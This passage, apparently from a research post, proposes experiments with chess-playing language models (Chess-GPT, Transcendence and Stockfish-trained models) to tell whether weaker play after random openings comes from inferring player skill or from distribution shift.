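If every player in the training data has about the same skill, estimating skill hardly improves a model's predictions. Suppose the strongest players in a narrow rating band blunder on 4 percent of their moves and the weakest on 5 percent. Two blunders in ten moves would raise the predicted blunder rate only from 4.5 to about 4.6 percent, and no history could raise it above 5 percent. A random opening should therefore hardly affect such a model's play if skill inference is the explanation.

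The Transcendence models are the closest available test, though their training games have only an upper rating limit. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 can't imitate anyone much weaker than its usual players, so skill inference predicts a smaller drop for it than for Chess-GPT. But its training games also contain more blunders, so a random opening may differ less from them, and distribution shift could also explain a smaller drop.

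A model trained only on games by strong players in a narrow rating band, such as 2,000 to 2,100, would be more informative. Its training games would vary little in skill, leaving it little to infer, and it would have seen fewer blunders. Skill inference predicts a small drop in its play after a corrupted history, while distribution shift predicts a drop at least as large as Chess-GPT's. Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games, so there may well be enough data for a narrow band.

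In each case, the comparison model should be about as strong in ordinary games as the model being tested. Karvonen's smaller model lost fewer rating points than the larger one after a random opening, although both were trained on the same games. A weaker model may therefore lose fewer points simply because its rating starts lower.

Another approach is to train on games where one side is always strong. Karvonen built a dataset in which Stockfish played White at full strength against weaker and equally strong versions of itself. He also included a small share of games against a program that moved at random, hoping this would make the model more robust. In these games, White plays excellent moves even after strange moves by Black, so a strange history no longer predicts weak play by White.

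In an online discussion, someone asked whether the model trained on Stockfish games handled unfamiliar inputs worse. Karvonen replied that that model was 100 to 200 rating points stronger in his tests, but he did not report a comparison on random openings.

An easy test is to have the model play White after a random opening. Its training games contain no weak White players, so skill inference predicts little or no drop in playing strength. A large drop would be strong evidence for distribution shift. If there were no drop, the reason might be that training on games against random movers had prepared the model for strange moves, so the experimenter should train a second model without those games. White is equally strong in both datasets, so any difference between the two models after a random opening would come from how much random play was in their training data.

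Balogh and Jelasity also trained a model on Karvonen's Stockfish games and released it, but they tried random openings only on their Lichess models. In their tests the model played Black, the side whose strength varies in the Stockfish games.

Training on random games alone would be a poor control. Balogh and Jelasity trained a model on 10 million random games, and it failed in 67.3 percent of games against a random White, compared with 10.7 percent for the Lichess model. Training on random moves therefore does not guarantee legal play, possibly because the model spreads its probability over many legal moves, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable one.

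A last option is to train Chess-GPT not to imitate weak players. An experimenter could continue its training on ordinary games by weak players, but train it to predict Stockfish's best move instead of the move the player made. Weak moves in the history would then no longer be a reason to predict more weak moves. If the model played well after familiar blunders but still badly after strange ones on the same boards, imitation of weak players would be a poor explanation for the remaining drop.
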